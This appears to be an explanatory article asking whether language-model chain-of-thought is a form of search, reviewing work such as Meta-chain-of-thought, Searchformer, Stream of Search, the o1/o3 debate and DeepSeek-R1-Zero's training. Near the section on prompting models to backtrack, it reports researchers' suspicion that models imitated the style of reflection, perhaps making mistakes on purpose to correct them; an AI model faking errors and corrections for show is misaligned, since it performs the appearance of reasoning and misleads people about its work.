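# Is chain-of-thought reasoning a form of search? Meta-chain-of-thought, learned world models and the prompt as goal

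## What would it mean for written reasoning to be search?

Chain-of-thought reasoning is the text that a language model writes on its way to an answer, including intermediate sums, cases and false starts. Developers now train many models to write a great deal of it, and the result often reads like the notes of a person solving a puzzle, who abandons one approach and goes back to try another. This resembles what artificial intelligence researchers have long called search, a procedure that generates alternatives, judges them against a goal and uses the judgments to decide what to try next. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) argued in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* that advanced models have learned to search within a single stretch of text. They call the exploration and checking that lead to a solution "Meta-chain-of-thought", to distinguish them from the tidy steps of the solution itself.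 A stronger claim, which builds on theirs, is that the model uses its own knowledge of the domain to predict what each step would lead to, and looks among those predictions for something that meets the goal stated in the prompt.

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over whether language models can plan. One camp holds that a system that produces text word by word cannot carry out the systematic search and backtracking that planning requires. The other cites strong results in mathematics, programming and strategy games. Both have argued mostly from final answers, which reveal little about the process that produced them.

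### How a language model writes its reasoning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text of n tokens is the product of these steps:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training on a large body of text adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of each token that came next. When the model generates text, it doesn't delete tokens. Once it has written "4 + 9", it has to continue from there, though it can go on to write that 4 + 9 was a bad choice.

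The network also does a limited amount of computation per token, which makes long calculations hard to finish in one step. Xiang and colleagues give the example of (x² − 1)(x + 1)/(x³ − x) − 1/x at x = π. The expression simplifies to 1, yet strong models of the time failed when they had to answer at once and did much better when prompted to think step by step. Each written step becomes input for the next, so writing more steps lets the network do more computation before it answers. These steps form a chain of thought (CoT). *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a series of coherent pieces of text that connect a question to its answer, with the model sampling each piece based on the question and the pieces before it.

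A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, a scoring procedure rewards those that end well, and an update to the weights makes similar attempts more likely. The model's chain of thought on one problem is called its reasoning trace, which can run to thousands of tokens.

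### The parts of a search

The textbook section *State Spaces* defines a search problem by a start state, the actions available in each state, a function that returns the next state, and a goal. Yao and colleagues tested language models on a small puzzle that has all of these. The player must make 24 from four numbers, here 4, 9, 10 and 13, by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number exactly once.

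| Part | What it is | In the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| State | All the information needed to predict the effect of an action and to tell whether the goal holds | The numbers still available |
| Action | A move open to the searcher in that state | Combining two of the numbers |
| Transition | The step from a state and an action to the next state | Replacing the two numbers with their result |
| Goal test | A check that is true only for solutions | One number remains, and it is 24 |
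| Value estimate | An estimate of how likely a partial solution is to lead to success | "10, 13, 13 looks hopeless" |
| Backtracking | Abandoning a line and returning to an earlier state | Going back to 4, 9, 10, 13 |

Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair allows six operations if the order of subtraction and division counts. That gives 36 first moves, 18 second moves and 6 last ones, or at most 3,888 complete lines of play. A computer can try them all, but larger problems have too many lines to try, so the program uses the value estimate to choose which few to explore. Classical programs often use a heuristic function as the estimate. *Heuristic Search*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines this function as an estimate of the cost of getting from a given point to a goal. Work on language models more often uses the estimated probability that a partial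 solution will turn out correct.

Suppose the player begins with 4 + 9 = 13. That leaves 10, 13 and 13, and no combination of those makes 24. Beginning with 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 6, 9 and 13, from which two more moves finish the puzzle. Drawn as a tree, with the untried moves left out, the search looks like this:

```
4, 9, 10, 13
├── 4 + 9 = 13      leaves 10, 13, 13    dead end
└── 10 − 4 = 6      leaves 6, 9, 13
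    └── 13 − 9 = 4      leaves 4, 6
        └── 6 × 4 = 24      goal
```

The same tree fits on one line of text:

> Make 24 from 4, 9, 10, 13. Try 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13, 13. Nothing there gives 24, so go back to 4, 9, 10, 13. Try 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9, 13. Then 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4 and 6, and 6 × 4 = 24.

The opening words, "Make 24", are the goal specification, which states what counts as a solution. A language model gets it from the prompt. The clauses that begin "which leaves" come from the world model, meaning whatever lets a system predict the next state from the current state and an action. "Nothing there gives 24" compares a predicted state with the goal. There are up to 108 ways to finish from 10, 13 and 13, so a model that writes that sentence without working through them is relying on a value estimate, which could be wrong. "Go back" is backtracking, and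 the failed branch stays in the text, where the model can still refer to it.

Xiang and colleagues describe reasoning as a decision process in which the state is the question plus everything written so far, the action is the next step, and the transition, in the simple case, appends that step to the text. Predicting this transition doesn't require a world model, because writing a sentence always makes the text one sentence longer. The prediction that can be wrong is the one stated in the sentence, such as the claim that 10 − 4 leaves 6, 9 and 13. Stone and Zhu warn students that "Your search is only as good as your models" in *Search*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin.

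Researchers also disagree about how broadly to define "search". In the narrow sense, it means going through possible actions and evaluating their consequences. In the broad sense, it means any general method that takes a description of a problem and returns a solution, including gradient descent, which improves a candidate by small steps along a slope. The narrow definition is better for written reasoning because it specifies what should appear in the text, while under the broad one almost any competent problem solver would count as searching.

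### Where a search can run, and what can replace it

In an external search, a separate program keeps track of the search tree and calls a language model. Yao and colleagues' program asked GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, for possible next steps, then asked it to grade each resulting state as sure, maybe or impossible, and kept the best five. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) uses the same method with a tight limit on computation, and stops at the first solution because each further call to the model takes a lot of computation. External search is clearly a form of search, since a programmer wrote the search procedure.

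In an in-context search, such as the line of text above, the model writes the proposals, the judgments and the returns to earlier states within one reasoning trace, without an outer program. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) built both external and internal search around a network trained on the text of board games. In the external version, a program used the network's predictions to grow a tree of possible moves. For the internal version, they trained the network on search trees written as text, so that it produced the tree and the chosen move in a single call.

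A latent search would run in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between reading the prompt and emitting a token, and would leave no written sign. A model might print (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) straight away after considering and rejecting 4 + 9 in its activations. Xiang and colleagues suppose that larger models can do more of the process internally. Only measurements inside the network can show whether a model has searched this way.

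A network can also do without search if training has given it a good policy, which is a direct mapping from situations to actions. Stone and Zhu distinguish reflex agents, which respond to the world as it is, from planning agents, which predict what would happen if they acted. A network that has seen many make-24 puzzles might solve 4, 9, 10 and 13 directly, without ever considering 4 + 9, because training has made that opening improbable. GPT-4 had no such policy for this puzzle in 2023. Yao and colleagues found that around 60% of its chain-of-thought attempts had already failed after the first step.

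A policy can play strong chess without tree search. Schultz and colleagues estimated their network's Elo rating at 2923 without it, about level with an earlier network that plays at grandmaster strength. With 2,000 simulated lines per move, the estimate rose to 3209, though they caution that the ratings with search are not accurate because those players are too slow for the fast games on which the scale is based. Search added nearly 300 points, but the policy supplied most of the strength, so an impressive answer is weak evidence that a search produced it. The boundary between policy and search is also not perfectly sharp. Even without tree search, the network listed candidate moves and estimated the chance of winning for each, but it did not follow any of them further.

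### Five tests

The claim that written reasoning is search contains five narrower claims, which researchers can check separately.

A trace passes the test of *form* if it shows alternatives being proposed, judged and, in some cases, abandoned. Anyone can apply the test by trying to draw the search tree from the text. A trace that goes directly to 10 − 4, 13 − 9 and 6 × 4 fails, even though its answer, 24, is right.

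*Use* concerns whether the text affects the answer. If the trace is a working search, the answer depends on the judgments in it. An experimenter could test this by deleting the sentence that rejects 4 + 9, or rewriting it to describe 10, 13 and 13 as promising, and checking whether the model reaches a different answer. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't use that sentence.

The test of *gain* compares the process with independent sampling, which means drawing many answers to the same prompt, each generated without access to the others. Both methods must use the same total number of tokens, because one long trace may contain as many as a dozen short attempts. Independent attempts can waste tokens by repeating a mistake. One may start with 4 + 9 and reach a wrong answer, and the next may start with 4 + 9 again. A search can abandon that line after one step and keep a record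 of having done so. Xiang and colleagues grant that, in theory, tree search adds no fundamentally new capability over parallel sampling, but they expect it to be more efficient.

The *world model* test requires predicted consequences to be accurate enough to search over. A model that writes 13 − 9 = 3 instead of 4 will be left with 3 and 6, which can't make 24, and will discard the branch that holds the solution. Even if each prediction is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a trace with 100 predictions has only about a 37% chance of containing no errors.

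*Retargeting* means changing only the stated goal and observing whether the process adapts. Suppose the prompt asks for 36 instead of 24. The transitions stay the same, but the judgments have to swap. Opening with 4 + 9 leaves 10, 13 and 13, which was a dead end for 24 but adds up to 36. Opening with 10 − 4 leaves 6, 9 and 13, which cannot reach 36. A searcher should now keep 4 + 9 and give up 10 − 4, but a policy that has only learned good openings for 24 has learned nothing that would make it switch. The textbook chapter *Searching for Solutions*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, notes more generally that an agent programmed for a fixed set of goals would not adapt when the goals change.

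Showing both form and use would establish that a model searches in its written text, at least in a modest sense. The stronger claim, that the model predicts consequences and treats the prompt as its goal, also requires showing a world model and retargeting. Gain helps determine whether the search is worth doing, but a model that searches badly and does worse than guessing is still searching.

Success on one test does not always carry over to the rest. Chen and colleagues studied models playing four-in-a-row, a board game. In their traces, the models looked several moves ahead, but the best predictor of the moves they chose was a formula that ignored everything beyond the first move. The list of candidate moves in the trace did help predict the choice, so part of the written search mattered, though apparently not the deeper part.

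A model can likewise have knowledge of the domain without using it. The chess network of Schultz and colleagues correctly predicted the board after a move in at least 99.6% of test positions, whether or not a search was running. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, found a sharper gap between knowledge and its use in small language models that they trained on tic-tac-toe by reinforcement learning. A simple classifier applied to the models' activations could distinguish, without error, legal boards from boards that no legal game can reach, yet the models still made ordinary moves on the impossible boards.

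Gain is equally weak evidence of the other properties, because a longer trace may improve answers by giving the network more computation, regardless of which alternatives the extra sentences describe. A retargeting test can produce both false positives and false negatives. A network trained on every target from 1 to 100 could switch from 24 to 36 by recall, so the test needs goals unlike those in training. A model might also run a real search, with accurate arithmetic and judgments that steer the answer, but be so heavily trained on 24 as the target that it keeps searching for 24 when the prompt asks for 36.

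## Can a model be trained to write out a search?

Several groups taught networks to write out searches before reasoning models became common. They used an ordinary search program to solve many puzzles, converted its log of every step into text, and trained a network on that text. Given a new puzzle, the network had to write the whole log itself. Most of these experiments date from 2024 and used networks that were tiny by current standards, but they are still useful because the researchers knew exactly which algorithm had produced the training text.

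### How the run of an algorithm becomes text

In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) used A\* (pronounced "A star"), a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A\* keeps a frontier of places it has found but not yet explored, and a closed set of places it has explored. For each place n, it records c(n), the cost of getting there from the start, and h(n), a heuristic estimate of the remaining cost. At each step, it moves the frontier place with the lowest c(n) + h(n) to the closed set and adds any new neighbours to the frontier.

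In a maze, the cost is the number of steps, and the heuristic is the number of steps that would remain if there were no walls. In this small maze, S is the start, G the goal and # a wall:

```
y = 1    S  .  .
y = 0    .  #  G
   x =   0  1  2
```

In the notation of Lehnert and colleagues, "create" adds a place to the frontier and "close" moves it to the closed set. Each line gives the x and y coordinates, then c(n), then h(n). One run of A* on this maze looks like this (the notes on the right are not part of the trace):

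```
create 0 1 c0 c3     start: no steps taken, 3 to go
close  0 1 c0 c3
create 0 0 c1 c2     the cell below
create 1 1 c1 c2     the cell to the right
close  0 0 c1 c2     dead end, nothing to add
close  1 1 c1 c2     return to the other branch
create 2 1 c2 c1
close  2 1 c2 c1
create 2 0 c3 c0     the goal
close  2 0 c3 c0
plan   0 1
plan   1 1
plan   2 1
plan   2 0
```

Both neighbours of the start have a total of 3, so A* could try either first, and here it tries the dead end. A* has no instruction for going back, so the return is visible only because the next cell it closes isn't adjacent to the last one.

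Gandhi, Lee and colleagues made the returns explicit in *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024). Their task was Countdown, a version of make-24 in which the target varies. Each state in the trace lists the target, the remaining numbers and the operations so far, and a return is written as "Moving to Node" followed by the node's label. The trace omits the heuristic values and the reasons for dropping a branch, so the network has to supply those in its activations. They left these out because they expected the network to form its own versions, which further training could then improve. Such a trace passes the test of form, but a reader can't see the value estimates that guide the search.

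### Training on searches and training on answers

Lehnert and colleagues trained some networks on search traces for mazes and others on only the mazes and their solutions. All were trained from scratch and had 15 million to 175 million parameters (adjustable weights). For more than 90% of the test mazes, the networks trained on traces reproduced the output of A*, often thousands of tokens long, without a wrong token. They also needed less data. With 100,000 training examples or fewer, the solution-only networks got much worse, and even the smallest trace-trained network beat a much larger solution-only one. The gap was wider on larger mazes.

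The advantage was smaller in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The table gives results on 200 unseen puzzles, each on a 7-by-7 grid with two boxes. Lehnert and colleagues further trained a trace-trained network on shorter traces and called the result "Searchformer".

| Network | Parameters | Solved | Solved by a shortest plan |
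|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 45 million | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| Search traces | 45 million | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Searchformer, third round | 45 million | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| Solutions only | 175 million | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| Search traces | 175 million | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| Solutions only | 757 million | 96.5% | 92.2% |

Traces helped the smallest network most. But the largest solution-only network solved more puzzles than any other, and Searchformer found the shortest plan for about three more puzzles in 200 than it did. The scoring was also generous, since each network had 64 attempts per puzzle and needed to succeed only once. Some Sokoban traces were almost 100,000 tokens long, and Lehnert and colleagues dropped every sequence longer than 10,000 because of memory limits. That probably removed the puzzles on which search would have mattered most.

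In Countdown the difference was much larger. Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 searches with twelve variants of depth-first and breadth-first search. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end before trying another, while breadth-first search advances several branches together. Two simple heuristics guided the searches. One was the distance between the target and the sum of the remaining numbers. In the earlier make-24 puzzle, 6, 9 and 13 add up to 28, which is 4 away from the target, while 10, 13 and 13 add up to 36, which is 12 away, so this heuristic favours the correct branch. The other was the distance between the sum of the remaining numbers and a factor of the target.

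Only 57% of these searches reached a solution. A network with 250 million parameters, trained on all of them including the failures, solved 51.27% of new problems. An identical network trained on 500,000 correct solutions solved 25.73%. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that networks benefit from seeing mistakes and recoveries. The result does show that messy examples can be more useful than clean ones, but not that search uses tokens efficiently. The search-trained network examined about 75 states in a typical successful trace, and Gandhi and colleagues counted a problem as solved if the correct path appeared in the trace, while the other network had one try. A fair test would let the solution-only network make many attempts at the same total length.

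The network did not simply copy one of the twelve search strategies it was trained on. Gandhi and colleagues measured the overlap between the states it visited and those each strategy visited, on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest match, depth-first search with the sum heuristic, scored 0.57, and the most distant scored 0.27. The network also had to do its own arithmetic, and made about two errors per trace. Many of those errors would have been on branches that led nowhere anyway, which may be why a search can still reach the answer when a single chain of calculations could not.

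Schultz and colleagues applied the method to chess with a network of 2.7 billion parameters. To teach it internal search, they trained it further on a mixture that was 40% search trees. These were minimax trees, which assume that each player will choose their best move. Stockfish, an existing chess program, supplied the evaluations. The prompt set how many candidate moves to consider and how far ahead to look. In a sample of 5,980 positions, the network wrote a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time, and it played better as the trees grew, up to four candidates and a depth of two.

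In one position they describe, the network's first evaluation favoured the wrong move. After writing out its three best candidates one step further, it switched to the only winning move. The written evaluations accompanied a change of answer here, but this is a single example. The 99.6% figure covers only the shape of the tree, not whether the evaluations in it were right. The prompt also fixed the breadth and depth, so the network did not choose how much to search.

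The external version of their search was more flexible. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly follows a path down the tree, favouring moves that look strong or that it has rarely tried, then evaluates the position it reaches and updates its estimates along the path. Such programs normally rely on a game engine for the rules. Schultz and colleagues instead had the network predict the legal moves and resulting boards, and discarded any branch where its output was unreadable. With only 100 simulated lines per move, the external search added 68 Elo points in chess and 244 in Connect Four, on scales that rate players only against others in the same tournament. For the internal version, they published only a graph of playing strength. They also stopped the internal version's games once one side had a decisive advantage, because the network sometimes moved pieces aimlessly in won positions.

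### Can the network improve on the algorithm it copied?

A network that only imitates A* is a slow way to run A*, so the more interesting question is whether further training can make it search better than A* does.

Lehnert and colleagues tried to shorten the traces. They first trained the network on traces from a version of A* that breaks ties at random, so that it learned to produce different traces for the same puzzle. They then sampled 32 traces for each training puzzle, kept the shortest if it ended in a shortest plan and was shorter than the original, and trained the network on the results. After three rounds, the network's traces on Sokoban puzzles that it solved optimally were 26.8% shorter on average than those of A*. The share of puzzles for which it found a shortest plan also rose, from 90.8% to 93.7%.

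They interpret this as the discovery of a more efficient search. That is plausible, since a better heuristic would let the network skip unpromising branches. But the same result would also appear if the network were relying partly on a policy, going more directly to the answer and writing out less search. The scores can't distinguish these explanations because they depend only on the final plan. Later experiments with corrupted A* traces exploited this limitation.

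*Dualformer* (2024) lets the user choose between policy and search. It trains a network on traces with parts removed at random, and a control word in the prompt then determines whether the network writes a search before its plan or gives the plan directly. Without the control word, the network may do either. The experiments also applied the idea to mathematics problems with two general-purpose language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

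Gandhi and colleagues used two methods to improve their Countdown network. In Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), the network generates traces, the experimenters keep those that reach the target, and the network trains on them. In Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment (APA), a form of reinforcement learning, a second copy of the network estimates how well a partial trace is going, and the reward depends on the trace's correctness and length.

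| Network | Solved, familiar targets | Solved, new targets | States visited per success | Arithmetic errors per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.3% | 49.0% | 75.0 | 2.2 |
| After STaR | 55.6% | 53.3% | 66.2 | 1.9 |
| After APA | 56.5% | 54.2% | 64.7 | 0.7 |

All four measures improved (the figures for states and errors are for familiar targets). Part of the gain probably came from better arithmetic, especially with APA, which cut the errors by about two thirds. However, STaR made the network jump more often to a node that did not exist in its own tree.

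The paper reports that the improved networks solved about 36% of a set of problems that the symbolic searchers had failed to solve when Gandhi and colleagues generated the training data. On a harder set, which none of the twelve symbolic strategies could solve, the networks solved only about 4%. The 4% is the better measure of whether the networks can solve problems that those strategies can't.

Like make-24, a four-number Countdown puzzle has few enough possible calculations for a computer to try them all. The twelve strategies failed because they were designed to discard branches, so a few hundred problems out of 10,000 is a modest improvement on deliberately weak search methods. Still, the result suggests that the networks had learned something more general than twelve fixed procedures.

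STaR throws failed searches away, which is a weakness. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) describes a way to use them. The method inserts the next correct step into a search that missed it, cuts off what followed, and has the network continue from there. The resulting text leads to a solution but still resembles what the network might have written, so the network can learn from it more easily than from a perfect solution.

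### From puzzles to mathematics

Programs can solve puzzles by searching, so logs of those searches are easy to produce. Most mathematics problems written in ordinary language have no such program, so researchers have had to find other sources of mistakes and recoveries.

The simplest method is to add the mistakes by hand. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2024) took correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and inserted wrong steps, each followed by a special token meaning "back" and then the right step. According to Xiang and colleagues, Ye's group tried error rates from 1% to 50%, and the highest rate raised accuracy on hard problems from 78% to 94%, compared with training on correct solutions alone. The network had only 124 million parameters. The gain is large, but the skill is narrower than search, because the network learns to retract the step it has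 just written, not to compare several alternatives or return to a much earlier point.

*Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) extends the idea. A network trained to go back one step can repeat the move, so in principle it can go back several. The method uses this backtracking to search when the network answers a question, without a separate model to score the steps. It then trains the network on what the search found, so that it can answer better without searching.

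Xiang and colleagues wanted traces of a full tree search over natural-language reasoning. They demonstrated the process on a single mathematics problem that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, had solved in 8 of 128 attempts. To estimate the value of a partial solution, they had the model complete it 128 times and counted how many completions reached the known answer. Repeating this throughout a Monte Carlo tree took up to 20 million tokens and up to half an hour, and cost about $100. At that price, 10,000 training examples, a fiftieth of the number Gandhi and colleagues had used, would cost around $1 million.

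Despite the computation it took, the trace wasn't very good. It repeated itself and backtracked many times, sometimes from partial solutions with a value of 1.0, meaning that every completion had succeeded. Xiang and colleagues blame the part of the algorithm that rewards trying unvisited branches. They also ran a search loosely modelled on A*, which always extends the partial solution with the highest value. This produced a smoother trace, with backtracking concentrated around a few key steps. Both procedures require the answer in advance, so in this form they can only produce training data.

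Joining whole attempts together takes less compute. Xiang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on sequences of up to seven wrong solutions followed by a correct one, and let it decide when to stop. It wrote more solutions for harder problems, averaging 2.45 at the easiest level and 5.84 at the hardest, but accuracy improved by only 2% over the model they started from. They suggest that the training text was too different from what the model would write itself, and that they had too little of it.

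Work on larger models has continued. The survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists ASTRO, a system by Kim and colleagues that teaches language models to reflect and backtrack within their own reasoning.

### Do written searches work on larger problems?

The main negative results come from *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024), which tested transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. The task used graphs, sets of points joined by one-way arrows. The network received a list of arrows, a start and a goal, and had to name the next point on a path from the start to the goal. Many reasoning problems have this structure. Finding a proof, for example, means finding a chain of "if A, then B" statements from the premises to the conclusion.

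In the first experiments, small transformers had to give the answer without writing out any steps. They learned to do this almost perfectly on graphs of up to 41 points, but only when the training examples ruled out shortcuts. In randomly generated graphs, the goal was usually one or two steps away, and networks trained on those graphs did badly when it was farther away. Fewer training runs succeeded as the graphs grew, and larger networks were no more reliable.

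Writing out a search helped networks learn it, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues gave networks a graph and the points that a depth-first search had visited so far, and asked for the next point. A three-layer network could learn this at every graph size they tested, whereas searching without written steps needs more layers as the path gets longer. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation overall. A second format, in which the network first chose a visited point and then one of its unvisited neighbours, also became harder to learn on larger graphs.

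These results seem to conflict with Searchformer's, probably because mazes are easier. Even a 10-by-10 maze from Lehnert and colleagues has 50 to 70 open cells, which is more than the number of points in any of these graphs. But a cell's coordinates reveal its possible neighbours and its rough distance from the goal, while the arrows in an arbitrary graph give no such hints. Saparov and colleagues also used far smaller networks than Searchformer. They accept that much larger models might learn to search, or that training on easy examples before hard ones might help. Their experiments are better evidence that search is hard to learn from examples than that large models can't do it.

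*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves a more optimistic result, that two layers are enough for efficient depth-first search in text. The first layer recovers which point led to which, and the second weighs moving forward against backtracking. For N points, a single layer would need a representation whose size grows at least as fast as N², while two layers need only about N log N. The paper also shows that gradient-based training on written traces can produce this behaviour, given a structured curriculum. This supports the idea that the architecture isn't the obstacle, but the theory so far covers only exact search with a fixed horizon, and large trained models appear to search approximately, using heuristics.

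## Does search-like reasoning come from search data or from reinforcement learning?

The networks in those experiments wrote out searches because their trainers gave them searches to copy. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it showed examples of long, self-correcting reasoning but did not publish the training method, so outsiders had to guess where the behaviour came from. Some thought a separate program was searching while the model answered. Others thought OpenAI had trained the model on written searches, or had rewarded correct answers until the model began to explore on its own.

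### The argument over o1 and o3

In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, the successor to o1. It scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles that require working out a rule from examples, and 87.5% with far more computation. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without the new training, had scored 5%. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, suggested in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that o3 searches over possible chains of thought, perhaps in a way similar to Monte Carlo tree search, with an evaluator model guiding it. He labelled this speculation. He thought o3's heavy use of computation fit this explanation, since a single task could take tens of millions of tokens and cost thousands of dollars. He also believed that such a system depended on chains of thought that human experts had produced and labelled.

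Earlier that month, Nathan Lambert had argued for a simpler explanation in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (Interconnects, 2024). He had once supposed that o1 used a verifier to choose among possible next steps. Now he proposed that o1 was one model writing one long chain of thought, trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning is itself a kind of search, but it happens during training.

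OpenAI had published a graph in which accuracy rose with the computation used to answer, and many readers took it as a sign of a search program that could be set to run for longer or shorter. Lambert showed how to get such a graph without a search program, by sampling many answers, grouping them by length and plotting the accuracy of each group. His recipe did include help from other language models, which he suspected found the mistakes in failed chains and supplied a corrected next step to continue from.

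After the o3 announcement, Lambert answered Chollet in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), proposing that o3 wrote many separate traces and returned the most common answer. ARC Prize had tested o3 with 6 samples per task and with 1,024. On 100 tasks, these runs used 33.5 million and 5.7 billion tokens, respectively. Both work out at about 56,000 tokens per sample, which is long but plausible for a single trace. On another 400 tasks, the averages differed more, at roughly 46,000 and 23,000. Tree search isn't needed to explain these token counts, though they don't rule out a smaller search within each sample.

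The best evidence on this point comes from Nat McAleese, who worked at OpenAI. In a post quoted by the blogger thezvi in *o3, Oh My* (2024), he called o1 "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning and said that o3 came from scaling up that training. This is strong evidence against a search program running alongside the model. But his description would also fit a model that OpenAI had trained to imitate thousands of written searches before the reinforcement learning began.

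### Why Xiang and colleagues expected search data to be necessary

Xiang and colleagues compared o1's trace on one mathematics problem with a trace they had produced by Monte Carlo tree search, and found similar jumps, returns and repetitions. From this they inferred that OpenAI had probably used examples of search in training, most likely at the start. They did not claim that o1 runs a tree search when it answers. The resemblance is suggestive, but one problem isn't enough to tell whether a model has copied searches or has come to write similar text for another reason.

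They also argued against the view that reinforcement learning alone could produce such reasoning, citing Lambert's post as an example. They pointed out that ordinary language models had already gone through a good deal of reinforcement learning and still rarely backtracked. Lambert's post contains a possible reply, that most of this earlier training shaped style and gave only a weak signal about correctness.

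Xiang and colleagues start their theoretical argument from the fact that a model facing a new problem doesn't know which solutions are correct. Standard reinforcement learning rewards a single attempt, so it favours the attempt most likely to succeed and gives the model no practice at learning from failure. Meta-reinforcement learning trains the model over a series of attempts at the same problem, with earlier attempts still visible, so that it can learn how to explore. Xiang and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Ghosh and colleagues that a policy trained in the standard way can do arbitrarily worse on new problems than the best policy that accounts for its own uncertainty.

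Let r(S, q) be 1 if solution S to question q is correct and 0 if not, and let S₁ to Sₖ be k successive attempts. The three objectives are:

```
standard RL    maximise the expected value of  r(S, q)
RL²            maximise the expected value of  r(S₁, q) + … + r(Sₖ, q)
E-RL²          maximise the expected value of  r(Sₖ, q)
```

RL² rewards every attempt, so using one to explore can lower the total reward. Suppose a model has two attempts. It can use a familiar method twice, with a 60% chance of success each time, or spend the first attempt on special cases, which never yields an answer but raises the chance of success on the second to 90%. Under RL², the familiar method earns 1.2 on average and exploration earns 0.9, so training favours the familiar method. E-RL² counts only the last attempt, so exploration earns 0.9 on average, compared with 0.6 for the familiar method, and training favours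 exploration.

The attempts can be incomplete. If the model can abandon an attempt early and return to any earlier point, the same objective can train a tree search written out as text. Xiang and colleagues proposed training first on written searches and then with an objective of this kind, rewarding the final solution and penalising the model for drifting too far from its initial behaviour. They called the first stage critical because text on the internet seldom contains backtracking.

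Their best evidence for E-RL² came from programming. In experiments by Gehring and colleagues, a model wrote a program, saw the results of public tests and tried again. It was rewarded only for how its final program did on hidden tests. This training raised the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B from 27.5% to 40.1%, while supervised training on examples left it at 27.2%. When all models could draw many samples, those trained with one attempt did worse than the original model, and those trained with three attempts did better.

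Kumar and colleagues found a related problem with supervised training on corrections. As training went on, their model got better at fixing mistakes in the old model's solutions and worse at fixing its own. A model that learns from its own current attempts doesn't have this mismatch. So the case for reinforcement learning was already strong in the literature that Xiang and colleagues relied on. They accepted it, but doubted that reinforcement learning could work without examples of search to start from.

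However, the theory doesn't prove that doubt correct. A single chain of thought can contain several attempts, and if the reward depends only on the final answer, the model is free to explore before giving it. Standard reinforcement learning on long traces then has much the same form as E-RL². Xiang and colleagues came close to this point when they granted that nothing in theory prevents a language model from producing such sequences. Their forecast therefore rested on how models behaved at the time.

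### Asking a model to backtrack

If models only need encouragement to explore, telling them to explore should be enough. Xiang and colleagues tested this on MATH, a set of competition problems, with models including Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their simplest prompts asked for a solution, with or without explicit steps. The "Think" prompt asked for an inner monologue and told the model it could revise and backtrack, and one version added three worked examples. "Think & Verify" also told the model to double-check any answer it was confident in and allowed about six attempts.

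They measured the effect by counting "regret", meaning phrases such as "I made a mistake" or "let me reconsider". Regret appeared in fewer than 0.5% of solutions under the simple prompts. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rate rose to 12.65% under "Think" and 25.67% under "Think & Verify". For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was only 1–4% under the strictest prompt.

Accuracy did not consistently improve. On the easiest problems, "Think & Verify" often more than doubled the number of tokens and left accuracy unchanged. Solutions with self-correction were also more likely to end in a wrong answer. This does not show that self-correction caused the errors, because a model probably expresses more doubt on problems it finds hard, and would have got more of those wrong anyway. Xiang and colleagues suspected that the models were imitating the style of reflection, perhaps even making mistakes on purpose so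 they could correct them. An instruction can evidently make a model write text that looks like a search without improving its answers much.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

A direct test of the forecast came in the same month, January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released two reasoning models and described their training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1-Zero, the more informative of the two for this question, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained only to predict text. DeepSeek gave it no worked examples of reasoning, but used a short template to instruct it to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another.

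The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and proper use of the tags. A program checked mathematical answers against the known result and ran code on test cases. The reward did not explicitly score checking, backtracking or comparing alternatives.

For each question the model wrote 16 traces, and the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compared them with each other:

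advantage of a trace = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, leaving aside the reward for format. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct trace has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the correct traces more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Because the advantage applies to the whole trace, the update also reinforces any false starts and recoveries that lead to a correct answer. If all 16 traces earn the same reward, the comparison provides no training signal.

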